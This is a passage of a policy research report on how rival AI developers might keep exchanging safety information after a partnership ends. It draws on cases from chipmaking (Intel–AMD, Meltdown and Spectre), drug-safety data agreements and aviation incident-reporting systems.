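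Losing a single outside collaborator can reduce an inventor's output. Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2026), in *Filling the Gap*, compared corporate inventors whose co-inventors had died with others whose co-inventors were similar but had not died. Over eight years, those who had lost a collaborator produced about 4% fewer patents, although the estimate was imprecise. When the collaborator had worked outside the company, they produced 8% fewer, or 14% fewer after weighting patents by quality.

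The researchers argue that a company may be able to keep a project going when it loses one of its own people, but is less able to replace another company's employee. A split between AI developers could cause a similar loss if it stopped their safety researchers from working together. The loss would probably be smaller than after a death, because researchers at rival companies can still meet at conferences and read each other's papers.

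Koval, Iurkov and colleagues (2025) analyzed 240 alliance terminations between 1985 and 2020 in *Shareholder value creation following terminations of technological alliance by innovative firms*. Some terminations raised shareholder value and others lowered it, depending partly on how new the company's internal and external knowledge was. Financial markets may therefore put little pressure on a developer to preserve a partnership, even if the partners also use it to share safety information.

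### Two Swedish companies after 1988

The break between Atlas Copco and Sandvik shows how a company can use knowledge from an alliance against its former partner. From 1947 the two Swedish companies sold rock-drilling equipment together and led the world market. Atlas Copco made the machines and dealt with customers, while Sandvik made the drilling tools. *Strategic Development After a Bitter Divorce* (Eriksson and Hallén, 2013) reports that Sandvik knew the market prices of its tools, but Atlas Copco did not know what they cost to make. This seems to have contributed to considerable mistrust at Atlas Copco.

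In 1988 Atlas Copco bought Secoroc, the second-largest maker of rock-drilling tools and a direct competitor of Sandvik. Sandvik's chief executive saw the purchase as a threat and ended the alliance with the required one year's notice.

*Strategic Development After the Dissolution of an Alliance*, a later version of the study that follows the companies to 2012, describes how Sandvik used that year. It had no sales force of its own for these products, so it built one of 170 people, hiring 40 of them from Atlas Copco. During the alliance, the companies had tacitly agreed not to compete for each other's staff. Sandvik also kept what it had learned about Atlas Copco's customers and prices, and it formed a new alliance with Tamrock, a Finnish machine maker that had been working with Secoroc.

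A price war followed during a recession. Both companies later spent more on research. Sandvik decided to raise R&D spending in this business from 2% of sales to 4%, and Atlas Copco, which was spending 3% in 1994, also aimed for 4%. Before the break, Atlas Copco's mining and construction sales had been about four times Sandvik's. By about 2003 Sandvik's were twice as large, partly because it had bought Tamrock.

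The incentive model predicts that partners will stop sharing once they know when their exchange will end. The Swedish case is consistent with this, since Sandvik spent the notice year preparing to compete. The study does not record what technical information still passed between the companies, but it does show that people carried commercial knowledge across the break. AI researchers who change employers could likewise carry safety practices and trade secrets.

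The researchers interviewed managers at both companies, which is an advantage over many earlier studies. In a review they cite, 27 of 45 studies of ended business relationships had collected data only from buyers or only from sellers. The researchers also showed the managers drafts, which helped correct mistakes but may have softened the account, because the managers still found the subject sensitive.

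### From patents to safety information

The finding that applies best to AI is that former partners can still understand each other's work, so they can make better use of a warning than an outsider could. Their staff keep this knowledge after a split, though it will become outdated as each company releases new models.

Some personal contact will probably survive too. Esade's explanation, the pharmaceutical case and von Hippel's interviews with steel engineers all support this. But neither Esade nor Holgersson and colleagues measured how much knowledge passed between friends, so their work doesn't show that such contacts could replace a formal channel.

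The patent results do not show that former partners will keep warning each other. Patents are public, so a company can learn from a former partner's patents without the partner's help or knowledge. An incident report reaches a rival only if someone decides to send or publish it. Companies also apply for patents to protect inventions they are proud of, whereas an incident report describes a failure. So a company could cite its former partner's patents as often as before while hearing nothing about the partner's accidents.

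The survival of an alliance also doesn't show that its members are sharing information. Two companies can tell each other very little while their joint venture continues, and they can still exchange warnings after it ends. Share prices are an even less direct measure of information sharing, because they reflect expected profits, and investors may never hear of an accident that a warning prevented.

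Patent data also reflect changes over years, but a warning about a flaw that attackers are already using may be useless after a few days. If an exchange of warnings broke down for three months and then recovered, the gap might not show up in the patent data, even if a preventable accident happened during it.

The life-science results may also overstate how much knowledge flows between former partners after a hostile break. Many alliances end without a quarrel, and Reuer and Zollo found that most of the biotech research alliances they studied ended for reasons other than failure. Hohberger and colleagues studied premature terminations, which can follow a change of strategy as well as a dispute. Former partners who parted amicably probably stay in touch more than those who parted on hostile terms.

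The results therefore apply more closely to some kinds of safety information than to others. Security practices and evaluation methods most resemble the technical knowledge in these studies, because companies publish some of them and employees take them to new jobs. Evaluation results are less similar, since a developer that loses access to a rival's model can no longer evaluate it. The patent data contain no close equivalent to incident reports and no equivalent to near misses.

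## What did chipmakers keep sharing after their partnerships broke down?

Chipmakers stopped handing over designs when their partnerships broke down, but companies that had been rivals for decades still cooperated when someone found flaws in all their products. The two best-documented cases involve Intel and AMD. In the 1980s Intel secretly decided to stop giving AMD its designs. In 2017 both companies took part in a confidential effort to fix the processor flaws known as Meltdown and Spectre. Both cases are about semiconductors, so any lesson for AI developers is an inference.

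### How Intel stopped sharing

In the early 1980s, computer makers did not like to depend on one supplier for a chip, so they preferred chips with a second source, a company that makes and sells another company's design under license. Intel wanted its 8086 processor to become the market standard, so it asked AMD to be the second source. To accept, AMD would have to abandon a partnership with another chipmaker, Zilog, and it had been unhappy with an earlier agreement with Intel. It therefore wanted assurance that Intel would not cut it off from the 8086's successors.

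The two companies signed a ten-year technology exchange agreement in February 1982. Either could cancel it after five years with a year's notice. A company would earn the right to make one of its partner's chips by developing chips that the partner accepted in exchange. It would then get a license and the technical information needed to manufacture the partner's chip, and would pay a royalty. A formula based on complexity and size set the value of each chip. Electronic Design's *A Conversation With Judge J. Barton Phelps* (2007) compares the system to collecting frequent-flyer miles.

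AMD and Intel disagreed from the start about what they had signed. AMD thought they would divide up the development work, while Intel saw the agreement as "little more than an armed truce", according to the California Supreme Court's opinion in *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (Werdegar, 1994). The court took its facts from Barton Phelps, the retired judge who arbitrated the case and read Intel's internal memos.

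Phelps found that in mid-1984 Intel decided to accept no more AMD products. It wanted to be the only maker of its next processor, the 386, and AMD could not earn the rights to the 386 if Intel took nothing in exchange. Intel also decided to keep this secret. An October 1984 memo set out a plan to reassure AMD through regular meetings while taking "no more AMD products under the current agreement". A 1986 memo recommended that Intel keep talking to AMD so that it would not turn to Hitachi or NEC.

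Intel withheld the 386 from AMD and also rejected an AMD graphics chip. It had promised to accept the chip if the companies could agree on the specifications, but it made no real attempt to agree. Intel also withheld technical advice. *AMD Awarded 386 Rights, $15 Million Damages* (Slater, 1992) quotes a memo whose writer admitted that Intel was asking AMD for a design, calling the result too slow, and refusing to explain the better method it knew of.

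Intel also failed to deliver information it already owed. It did not send updates for an earlier processor, the 80286, on time or in the proper form, and it never delivered the manufacturing package for another chip, the 8087. The 80286 updates are the closest thing in this case to safety information, because chipmakers often revise a design to correct errors. Slater does not report whether these updates corrected errors.

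Intel did not have to accept AMD's products. Phelps found them inferior and thought Intel had sound business reasons for refusing them, according to the appeals court ruling in FindLaw's *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corporation*. Phelps faulted Intel for concealing its decision, and wrote that it should have ended the agreement if it could not negotiate in good faith. Andy Grove, Intel's chief executive by the time of the award, replied that the memos reflected frustration with AMD's failure to deliver products, and that Intel had repeatedly tried to find terms that would work.

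AMD kept believing for about two years that the agreement had a future. During that time it could have looked for another partner or prepared to reverse-engineer the 386 (work out its design by taking the chip apart). Phelps put much of the blame on AMD, which had guessed by mid-1985 that Intel would not accept its products. AMD still did not release its own version of the 386 until March 1991.

Park and Russo found that electronics joint ventures between competitors often failed, and Intel's internal memos show how one partnership between competitors did. The incentive model's prediction about a known end date assumes that both partners know the date. Here only Intel knew that the exchange was over, and it did not give formal notice until April 1987, almost three years after its decision.

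Similarly, an AI developer that planned to leave a partnership could stop reporting near misses but still attend the regular safety meetings. Its partner might then take the lack of reports as good news and put off building its own tests. The harm would begin before outsiders could see that the partnership was breaking down.

### How long the legal remedy took

When a lawyer first asked Phelps whether he had time for the case, the estimate was five to six weeks. The arbitration lasted four and a half years, with 355 days of hearings, and the appeals took almost three more years.

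| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-1984 | Intel secretly decides to take no more AMD products |
| April 1987 | AMD asks a court to order arbitration, and Intel gives notice to end the agreement |
| October 1990 | Phelps finds that Intel acted in bad faith but did not owe AMD the 386 |
| February 1992 | Phelps awards AMD money and legal rights |
| June 1993 | An appeals court removes the 386 rights from the award |
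| December 1994 | The California Supreme Court restores them by four votes to three |
| January 1995 | The companies settle all their lawsuits |

AMD had asked for $2.2 billion. Phelps awarded it about $15 million for the 80286 updates and the 8087 package, but he let Intel keep $23 million in royalties that AMD had paid under protest, which left Intel $8 million ahead. Phelps said he would have awarded AMD at least $268 million for the loss of the 386 if AMD's own inertia had not been to blame.

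Phelps awarded AMD one dollar for Intel's bad faith and a permanent right to use any Intel technology contained in AMD's own version of the 386. This protected AMD from lawsuits but gave it no new information. He did not order Intel to hand over the 8087 package, because the chip was obsolete by then.

In the settlement, AMD agreed to pay Intel $58 million and Intel agreed to pay AMD $18 million. AMD also got a perpetual license to the microcode (built-in instructions) in Intel's 386 and 486 chips. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Grove and AMD's chief executive, Jerry Sanders, had once been friends but had not spoken since 1986.

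A court would be even less help to a developer that needed a safety warning within days. Damages would also be hard to prove, because a developer that had missed a warning would have to show that the warning would have prevented its accident. Phelps called AMD's losses from the bad faith "immeasurable". The threat of a lawsuit might still deter a partner from concealing information, particularly since its memos could become evidence. Phelps gave each company 52 days to examine the other's documents, and AMD learned from them what Intel had hidden.

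AMD and Intel later licensed each other's patents, but their *Patent Cross License Agreement* (2001) rules out any "obligation to furnish any technical information or know-how". This disclaimer remains in force after the agreement ends, which shows that a survival clause can preserve the absence of a duty to share as well as the duty itself. After further disputes over patents and competition law, AMD and Intel (2009) announced another settlement in November 2009, with a new five-year cross-license.

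### SEMATECH and the limits of joint research

Chipmakers were reluctant to reveal how they made their chips even when a partnership held together. Fourteen American companies, including Intel and AMD, founded the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987, and the federal government paid about half the cost. SEMATECH originally planned to develop manufacturing processes jointly, but members did not want to expose their own, so it moved toward improving the equipment they all bought from outside suppliers. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, and Harris followed in 1993.

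Intel and AMD stayed in SEMATECH throughout their arbitration. This suggests that companies can belong to a common forum while they are in a legal dispute with each other, though membership alone does not show how much they told each other. The consortium could keep rivals working together by changing its program to avoid their most sensitive knowledge, but that knowledge might have been what other members most wanted.

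### Meltdown and Spectre

By 2017 Intel and AMD had been open rivals for about thirty years. That June, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, told Intel, AMD and the chip designer Arm about serious flaws in their processors. The flaws came from features that make processors faster, and they could let an attacker read memory that should be off limits, including passwords and encryption keys. Shared cloud computers were particularly at risk.

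The companies followed a custom called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the companies that can fix it, and everyone involved keeps it secret under an embargo until those companies have prepared a fix and told the public. *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (Manion, 2018) explains the custom and how the companies applied it. Manion worked at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a Carnegie Mellon University group that had been coordinating such disclosures for 30 years.

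Project Zero gave the chipmakers its usual 90 days, Reuters reported. After consulting the companies, it extended the embargo to January 9, 2018, because the fixes were complicated. After a core group developed the fixes, Intel told some customers, including computer makers and cloud providers, what they needed to know to install them. Intel (2018) told Congress that these customers had to agree to keep the information confidential until January 9.

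The embargo failed, and Google and the chipmakers disclosed the flaws on January 3, six days earlier than planned. Information about the flaws had begun to appear in public in November. Around the new year, the technology news site The Register reported on them and a tweet drew wider attention, according to CyberScoop.

Manion thought a case this big was unlikely to stay secret for the embargo's length of about six months. Chipmakers could not solve the problem alone, because most fixes needed changes to operating systems as well as to the processors' built-in code. More and more companies therefore had to know about it, and each one added to the risk of a leak.

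### Who heard late

CERT/CC and the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, learned of the flaws when the public did. Intel spoke to US-CERT on January 3 and January 5. According to MeriTalk, senators later questioned twelve technology companies, and only IBM said it had contacted the government before the flaws became public.

Chipmakers notified some Chinese companies earlier, during the embargo, and witnesses told a Senate committee that those companies had probably passed the information to Chinese officials, according to a summary of Nextgov's *The Chinese Government Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs*. The witnesses did not document a leak, but the order of notification is not in doubt. Senator Bill Nelson called it "totally unacceptable", Bay News 9 (2018) reported.

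Intel defended the secrecy. It had seen no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws, and it argued that telling more organizations would have raised the risk of a leak without speeding up the fixes. It thought the danger to most industrial control systems, which run much critical infrastructure, was probably low. Intel also said it had planned to brief governments before January 9, but the leak came first. Even Microsoft's program for warning governments would have been too late, because it gives them only five days' notice.

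Manion called the process "reasonably successful" but thought the companies had worried too much about early publication. CERT/CC usually tells more organizations, and in tens of thousands of cases he could recall only a few leaks by those it had notified. He also said the companies could have informed the US government sooner. Neither side was neutral, since Intel was defending its own decisions and Manion's group was among those left out. But his recollection of past cases is some evidence that telling more organizations doesn't necessarily lead to leaks.

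Surprise and haste also caused new problems. Some Microsoft updates stopped computers with AMD processors from starting. An early fix for two older versions of Windows let any user take complete control of the machine. Manion attributes such failures to the complexity of the flaws and, in some cases, to a lack of time to prepare, so more advance notice might have prevented some of them.

### Why the warnings got through

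The 2017 case is weaker evidence of goodwill between rivals than it appears. Google warned both Intel and AMD, so neither had to warn the other. Google bought processors and made operating systems, but did not compete with them in selling processors. Manion says the chipmakers cooperated, but neither he nor Intel records what Intel and AMD told each other directly.

Google's role is probably the best explanation for why the warning reached every chipmaker. No chipmaker had anything to gain from staying silent, because Google had already told the other chipmakers and would eventually tell the public.

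The shared flaw helps explain why the companies kept cooperating. If one of them had published early, attackers could have exploited the flaw in the others' products before a fix was ready. The chipmakers also depended on the same few operating-system makers. But a shared flaw would not necessarily have led one chipmaker to warn another. If Intel had discovered the problem alone, it could have fixed its own processors first and hoped to win customers from AMD.

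The disclosure custom mainly helped the companies cooperate by giving them a familiar procedure and a usual deadline, so old rivals did not have to negotiate everything from the beginning. It did not determine whom to tell. Manion notes that coordinators sometimes withhold a warning from a company if its disclosure policy conflicts with the embargo or if they do not trust it to cooperate. Coordinators of a similar exchange in AI could leave out a developer with a reputation for breaking agreements.

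The two Intel–AMD cases cannot show which of these explanations matters most, because the 1980s partnership had no shared flaw, outside discoverer or custom of disclosure. The information also differed. The 386 design was the product itself, so giving it away would have created a competitor, whereas a warning about a flaw gives its recipient much less to sell.

SEMATECH helps a little to separate the explanations. Its members cooperated on equipment they all used, with no outsider to report flaws and no deadline for publishing them. So a shared problem can be enough for some cooperation, at least when the government pays half the cost. But this doesn't show that companies will admit their own failures, because better equipment benefits everyone without embarrassing any member.

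### What AI has in common with the chip industry

AI developers already share problems that outsiders discover. As with the processor flaws, one outsider, the testing company Irregular, warned four competing developers about the breaches during its tests. But the developers' separate announcements suggest they did not follow a common disclosure date.

Irregular was also in a weaker position than Google's Project Zero, which could set a deadline and publish when it passed. A tester that depends on AI developers for work may be bound by confidentiality terms and could lose customers if it published without their agreement. An outside group that finds a flaw is therefore most useful if it can warn every affected developer and, if necessary, the public.

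The disclosure custom may be harder to transfer to AI. An embargo normally ends when a fix is ready, but a developer may not be able to tell when it has fully corrected a model's dangerous behavior. Manion describes disclosure between one researcher and one company as "largely a solved problem", but disclosure among several companies as unsolved. Rival AI developers would need the second kind if their models shared a flaw.

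They would also need to decide in advance when to tell governments. Intel had put off briefing governments until the last six days of the embargo, and by then the flaws were public.

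## How do drug companies keep exchanging safety data after a partnership ends?

Drug companies have a strong reason to keep exchanging safety data after a partnership ends, because a regulator can punish the company that holds a drug's approval if it fails to report side effects. The chipmakers' disclosure custom carried no such penalty. Partners organize the exchange through a safety data exchange agreement, also called a pharmacovigilance (monitoring medicines for harm) agreement. These agreements are the closest existing model for safety sharing that outlasts an alliance. The rules are public and detailed, but there is much less evidence of what former partners send each other. Any lesson for AI is an inference from the drug industry.

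### Why partners pool their reports

Two companies often sell the same drug, usually because one has licensed it to the other for certain countries or uses. A rare side effect may then appear in both companies' patients without either company seeing enough cases to notice a pattern.

Suppose a drug causes a dangerous reaction in 2 of every 10,000 patients treated for a year, and each company has 5,000 patients. Each should expect one case a year, and a single case could easily be a coincidence. If the cases are independent, each company has about a 26% chance of seeing two or more in a year. With a shared database, the chance that they see two or more between them is about 59%.

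Partners often agree that one of them will keep a global safety database. Lyra, which licensed a drug to Lian, keeps the database at its own expense and gives Lian access, according to the contract text in Law Insider's *Marketing authorization and pharmacovigilance*. Lyra and Lian each report to the regulators in their own territory. In a license between AMAG and Palatin, the licensee, AMAG, keeps the database, according to Law Insider's *Common use of Adverse Event Reporting Clause in Contracts*.

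### From a side effect to the regulator

Suppose a doctor in the United States tells a drug's distributor that a patient's liver tissue has begun to die. The drug's label mentions only raised liver enzymes, a milder sign of liver trouble. US rules would treat the reaction as unexpected because it is more severe than the label describes. It would also count as serious if, for example, it put the patient in the hospital.

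A distributor named on the label can report the case directly to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, or pass it to the company that holds the drug's approval. If it passes the case to the company, it must do so within five calendar days under section 314.80 of the federal drug regulations, published in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*. The distributor must also keep a copy of the report and a record of when the report was received and sent.

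The approval holder adds the case to the database and must report it to the FDA within 15 calendar days of receiving it. As the rule is worded, up to 20 days can therefore pass between the doctor's call and the FDA's receipt of the report. The holder must also investigate promptly and send any new information within another 15 days.

For clinical trials, a different rule, section 312.32 in eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, requires the trial's sponsor to warn participating investigators as well as the FDA. For the European Union, Pharmanow's *GVP Module VI ICSR reporting EU* gives deadlines of 15 and 90 days, counted from when anyone on the approval holder's staff has the minimum information for a valid report.

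| Type of case | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline in calendar days |
|---|---|---|
| US trial: serious and unexpected, with evidence that the drug caused it | Sponsor, to the FDA and investigators | 15 after deciding that the case qualifies |
| US trial: as above, but fatal or life-threatening | Sponsor, to the FDA | 7 after first receiving the information |
| US market: serious and unexpected | Approval holder, to the FDA | 15 after receipt |
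| US market: the same case, if another company on the label receives it | That company, to the approval holder instead of the FDA | 5 after receipt |
| EU market: serious | Approval holder, to the EU's central database | 15 after receipt |
| EU market: not serious, and within the EU | Approval holder, to the EU's central database | 90 after receipt |

Most other US cases go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and then annual.

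In the EU, the duty to have a safety agreement comes from Module I of the good pharmacovigilance practices, the official guidance on how companies should run their safety systems. Medicines for Europe, an industry association, says in its position paper *When is a Pharmacovigilance Agreement PVA required for a Marketing Authorization Holder* (2023) that a company needs an agreement when it enters a partnership that affects its safety system, even indirectly, or when it subcontracts safety work. A clause in the main contract can be enough.

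The English text of Module I published by Romania's medicines agency, ANM (2013), recommends that contracts between partner companies set out definitions, tasks, deadlines, data exchange and database upkeep. It also recommends regular audits of the other company. The approval holder keeps ultimate responsibility for any work the contract delegates, so it can't excuse a missing report by blaming its partner.

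### What continues after termination

The approval holder still has these duties after a partnership ends. The British medicines regulator, MHRA (2018), requires holders to have access to their safety records even after an agreement ends or a product is transferred. It suggests they keep copies of records that exist nowhere else, because a company that loses its data may have to rebuild the database. Holders must keep records of side effects for ten years under the US rule, and in the EU for as long as the authorization lasts plus at least ten years.

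The other partner's legal duties depend on whether it still sells the drug. Under the US rule, a company whose name stays on the label must keep reporting serious, unexpected cases. A company that has left the market has no such duty, so its former partner may need a contract requiring it to forward a doctor's letter that arrives a year later.

A contract can leave drug companies with no duty to share safety data after their partnership ends. The *Product License Agreement* (1985) that Amgen, a biotech company, filed with the US securities regulator gave Ortho, a Johnson & Johnson company, rights to three products. One was erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells. A clause headed "Continuing obligations" required each company to tell the other about adverse drug reactions, but only "during the term of this AGREEMENT". This duty would have ended with the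 license unless the agreement's survival clause extended it.

Yet if the license had ended because Amgen defaulted, Ortho could have kept making and selling EPO, and Amgen could have kept selling it too. The duty of confidentiality would have lasted three more years, with an exception for disclosures required by law. This exception protected reports to regulators, but a voluntary warning to another company could still have been a breach.

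Other contracts provide for safety work after termination. A license quoted in Law Insider's *Pharmacovigilance obligations* requires the licensee to maintain its safety systems until the license ends or, if any duties survive it, until the licensee has fulfilled them. The clause sets no number of years, so how long the licensee must maintain the systems depends on those duties.

What happens to the database depends partly on which partner kept it. If Lyra's license to Lian ended, Lyra would already have the worldwide database and would need only Lian's latest cases. Palatin would be in a weaker position if it took its drug back from AMAG, because AMAG kept the global records. Neither US rule assigns the cost of a transfer, so the partners have to agree on who pays. Lyra's promise to pay for its database does not settle who would pay for a handover, and it is unclear which side usually does.

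A poor handover of safety data can leave regulators uninformed. MHRA inspectors have found companies that had not made sure the transferred data were complete and accurate by the time the data were needed. As a result, the companies fell short in looking for new risks, writing periodic reports and submitting individual cases. MHRA recommends that contracts specify who owns the data and how long the transition will last.

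Companies are wise to agree early on how they will keep exchanging safety data, because they can't count on an orderly ending. *Termination outcomes in research alliances* (Reuer and Zollo, 2005) classified 15% of the terminated biotech alliances it examined as successes and 34% as failures. In the other 51%, the contract expired or one partner withdrew. Prior work with the same partner improved outcomes more in alliances without shared ownership than in those with it. Experience with alliances in general did not help, and complex alliances ended worse. These outcomes describe the alliances as a whole and don't measure how partners handled safety data, but a partner that can withdraw alone can also leave before anyone has planned a handover.

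### Amgen and Johnson & Johnson

Amgen and Johnson & Johnson spent seven years in arbitration over EPO while both kept selling it. Amgen sold it in the United States as Epogen for dialysis patients, and Johnson & Johnson sold it as Procrit for other uses. In an earlier dispute over their 1985 agreement, an arbitrator awarded Johnson & Johnson's Ortho subsidiary $164 million in 1991 because its product had reached the US market 19 months late, the trade publication Pink Sheet reported.

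In August 1995 Amgen began a new arbitration, accusing Johnson & Johnson of selling Procrit for dialysis and seeking to terminate its license. In October 2002 the arbitrator ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $150 million but let it keep the license, according to Pink Sheet's *Amgen/J&J Procrit arbitration*. Amgen (2002) announced that the arbitrator had found Johnson & Johnson's conduct illegal, egregious and indefensible. The relationship had broken down, but the license stayed in place, so the duty to exchange reports of adverse reactions remained in force throughout.

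From 1998, during the arbitration, doctors reported more and more cases of pure red cell aplasia (PRCA) in patients taking EPO drugs. Patients with this rare disorder develop antibodies to erythropoietin and stop making red blood cells. More than 90% of the cases involved Eprex, the version that Johnson & Johnson sold outside the United States. For patients with chronic kidney disease, *Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta in patients* gives rates of 0.2 to 4.5 cases per 10,000 patient-years on Eprex, compared with 0.06 to 0.2 on the American brands, Epogen and Procrit.

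The probable cause was a change in the formula. *Pure red cell aplasia and anti-erythropoietin antibodies in patients on hemodialysis* explains that Eprex contained polysorbate 80 as a stabilizer instead of human albumin, a blood protein. Nearly all the patients had also injected the drug under the skin. Cases peaked in 2001, and the disorder became rare after Johnson & Johnson reformulated Eprex and regulators and companies issued new safety guidance. Comparing Eprex with other versions of the drug was useful because they had the same active ingredient. A company with data only on Eprex could have seen that cases were rising, but not that similar products had far fewer.

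No public account seems to show how reports of PRCA passed between the two companies. Amgen's announcement of the 2002 ruling is about sales and damages, and the documents from the earlier arbitration were not public. We therefore can't tell from this case whether the dispute delayed a warning.

The 1985 license may not have covered the most important reports, because an agreement limited to one market can leave out a danger that appears first in another. For EPO, the license applied only to the United States and excluded dialysis, while most of the PRCA cases were in kidney patients taking Eprex. The license mentions a separate agreement between Ortho and Kirin-Amgen, an Amgen joint venture, and that agreement may have had its own reporting duty.

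Amgen added a warning about the disorder to Epogen's label, bringing it in line with Procrit's, according to a headline listed with Pink Sheet's *Aranesp Related To Four Cases Of PRCA, Far Below Eprex Rate* (2003). So two brands of the same drug seem to have carried different warnings for a time. Amgen may have lacked its partner's information, or it may have had the same reports and drawn a different conclusion.

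The same article reports that Amgen had found four PRCA cases among patients taking Aranesp, its newer anemia drug, and said the rate was far below Eprex's. When a company shares candid safety data, a competitor may therefore use the comparison to promote its own product.

### Why a legal duty survives a quarrel

The incentive model shows why a penalty can keep reports moving when goodwill has gone. Suppose a regulator catches a company that withholds a report with probability q and imposes a penalty worth F. Withholding saves the company c − s but costs it qF on average, so it will report if

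qF ≥ c − s.

The condition doesn't include d, the weight a company gives to future exchanges, so it can hold even if the partners expect never to deal with each other again. In the earlier example, c was 9 and s was 1 after the rupture. If the regulator catches a quarter of the companies that withhold reports, F must be at least 32, a little over three times what one period of the rival's information is worth. The FDA can impose a much larger penalty by withdrawing a drug's approval and stopping its sale.

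A regulator can probably also spot missing reports more easily when both companies work on the same drug. If one reports many cases of a side effect and the other reports none, the regulator has a reason to ask why. Both US rules also make reporting less risky by letting a company file a report without admitting that its drug caused the harm, though the report could still come up in a lawsuit.

This protection mostly covers reports to regulators and the approval holder that has to file them. It gives less help to a company that wants information back from a former partner. The US rule on marketed drugs requires a holder to review the safety information it obtains or receives, but not to send everything it knows to another seller.

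Regulators can fill part of this gap. The FDA sometimes forwards reports to approval holders. For some medicines authorized across the EU, Module I calls for contracts between companies with separate authorizations, so they can monitor safety using "complete worldwide data sets".

### Late reports, duplicates and disputes over cause

The exchange can still fail when companies disagree about whether a drug caused the harm. In a clinical trial, the usual 15 days begin only when the sponsor decides that a case qualifies, which requires evidence of a causal link. One case may be enough if drugs are well known to cause that type of injury. For a common illness, the sponsor may have to compare how often it occurs in treated and untreated patients. Two partners could therefore disagree about whether the 15 days had begun for the same case.

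The rules limit this problem for the most urgent trial cases and for drugs already on the market. A trial sponsor must report a fatal or life-threatening reaction within seven days of receiving the information. Once a drug is on the market, its approval holder must report serious, unexpected events whether or not it thinks the drug caused them. Former partners therefore don't have to agree on the cause before one of them reports a case to the FDA.

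Duplicate reports are another weakness. If a doctor tells both companies about one patient and each files a report, the side effect looks more common than it is. This is why the US rule lets a distributor report to the approval holder instead of the FDA. *GVP Update 2017* (2017) notes that the EU's medicines agency has published separate guidance on duplicates. After the partnership ends, the companies may stop comparing their lists, which would make duplicates harder to spot. Each could also assume that the other had reported a case when neither had.

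The MHRA does not arbitrate private contract disputes, and it advises companies to agree in advance on how they will resolve disagreements about safety decisions.

### Which AI partnerships are similar

The drug companies' approach fits best when one company licenses or hosts another's AI model. For example, Microsoft licenses OpenAI's models, so an incident at Microsoft could reveal a flaw in a model that OpenAI also sells. The two companies could agree by contract to keep a shared record of incidents for as long as both offered the model, even if they became hostile. But without a law requiring incident reports, the contract would give them weaker protection than drug companies have.

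PRCA also suggests that that record should describe the version of the model involved as well as the harm. A company that hosts a model may add its own safeguards or instructions, or train the model further. If a dangerous behavior appeared on only one company's service, comparing the two companies' versions could help show which change had caused it.

The comparison with drug companies is weaker once a partner stops offering the model. If Cursor no longer offers OpenAI's models, it will have no new incidents involving them to report. Cursor might still have old records that OpenAI needs, or discover later that an earlier incident was more serious than it looked.

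Two labs with separate models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are more like companies selling different drugs. An incident involving Claude does not count as a case in an OpenAI model's safety record, although both models may share a weakness. US drug rules do not require companies with different drugs to exchange reports directly. They rely more on the regulator, which receives reports from all the companies, and on published research to reveal dangers that several products share.

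Labs with separate models may still use the same contractor. The MHRA recommends that when a contractor handles safety work for several drug companies, its contracts require it to share anonymized inspection findings that could affect its other clients. AI developers could include the same requirement in their contracts with a shared testing company such as Irregular, so that the other labs would learn about a problem found at one lab even if the labs were not in contact.

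## How do airlines, engine makers and space agencies share safety data with rivals and adversaries?

Competing American airlines routinely share accounts of their own mistakes, including many near misses that no law requires them to report. They can do this because an intermediary hides which airline each account came from. The airlines have not fallen out with each other, so their example shows how rivals share safety information in ordinary times, but not what sharing would survive a rupture. Rolls-Royce's exit from an engine consortium provides better evidence on that, as do the American and Russian space agencies, whose governments became open adversaries in 2022. All these cases come from aerospace, so any lesson for AI developers is an inference.

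### Following a near miss

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an air traffic controller while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told United, which had no way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA (2021) tells this story to explain why it set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976 with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation.

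The FAA pays for ASRS, but NASA runs it. The FAA had recognized that pilots would not trust a reporting system run by the agency that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. (AOPA is an association of pilots and aircraft owners.)

If a crew made United's mistake today, the captain could send ASRS a confidential report, and the FAA would then waive any fine or license suspension. An FAA circular quoted in NASA's program briefing sets out this limited immunity. The mistake must have been unintentional and involved no crime or accident. The pilot must also file within ten days and have no other violation in the previous five years.

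At least two analysts would read the report and identify the hazard. If it needed urgent action, they could alert the FAA or someone else able to fix it, AOPA explains. They would then remove anything that identified the captain or the airline and add the report to a database, where other airlines could learn about the mountain.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) rarely issues alerts. By September 2017 it had received over 1,485,000 reports and issued over 6,350 alerts, or about one for every 234 reports (NASA, 2017). The other reports are useful mainly because analysts can search them for patterns. People in aviation trust the system enough to have filed more than 106,000 reports in 2023. NASA says ASRS has never revealed a reporter's identity.

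The captain can file a report without the airline's permission. A quarrel between two airlines could easily end a data exchange run by their managers, but it would not stop their pilots from reporting. A similar system for AI could take reports directly from engineers.

But voluntary reports cannot show how often something happens, because nobody knows how many crews did not report it. A second program, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), helps to fill this gap. The FAA and the industry launched it in October 2007, according to its *About* page. Airlines contribute flight recorder data and reports from crews and mechanics, and analysts combine these with air traffic records. In the Dulles example, analysts could check how many other flights had come too close to the same mountain.

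The airlines give these data to MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, rather than to each other or to the FAA. MITRE holds the data in a form that does not identify the airline, under agreements between ASIAS and the participants. MITRE, which neither competes with airlines nor regulates them, is a trusted intermediary, a third party that collects information from competitors, removes what is commercially sensitive and passes on the rest. Eleven years after the launch, 47 airlines, 88 business aviation operators and 12 universities were taking part, according to Mark in *NBAA Encourages Members to Participate in Safety Data Sharing*.

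Regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions decide how to address hazards through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which the FAA and the industry formed in the late 1990s. Its members study accidents and pooled data, agree on the likely causes, and choose safety measures that the companies mostly adopt voluntarily. For the Dulles hazard, they might recommend clearer charts or new training. ASIAS data could later show whether fewer planes were flying too low.

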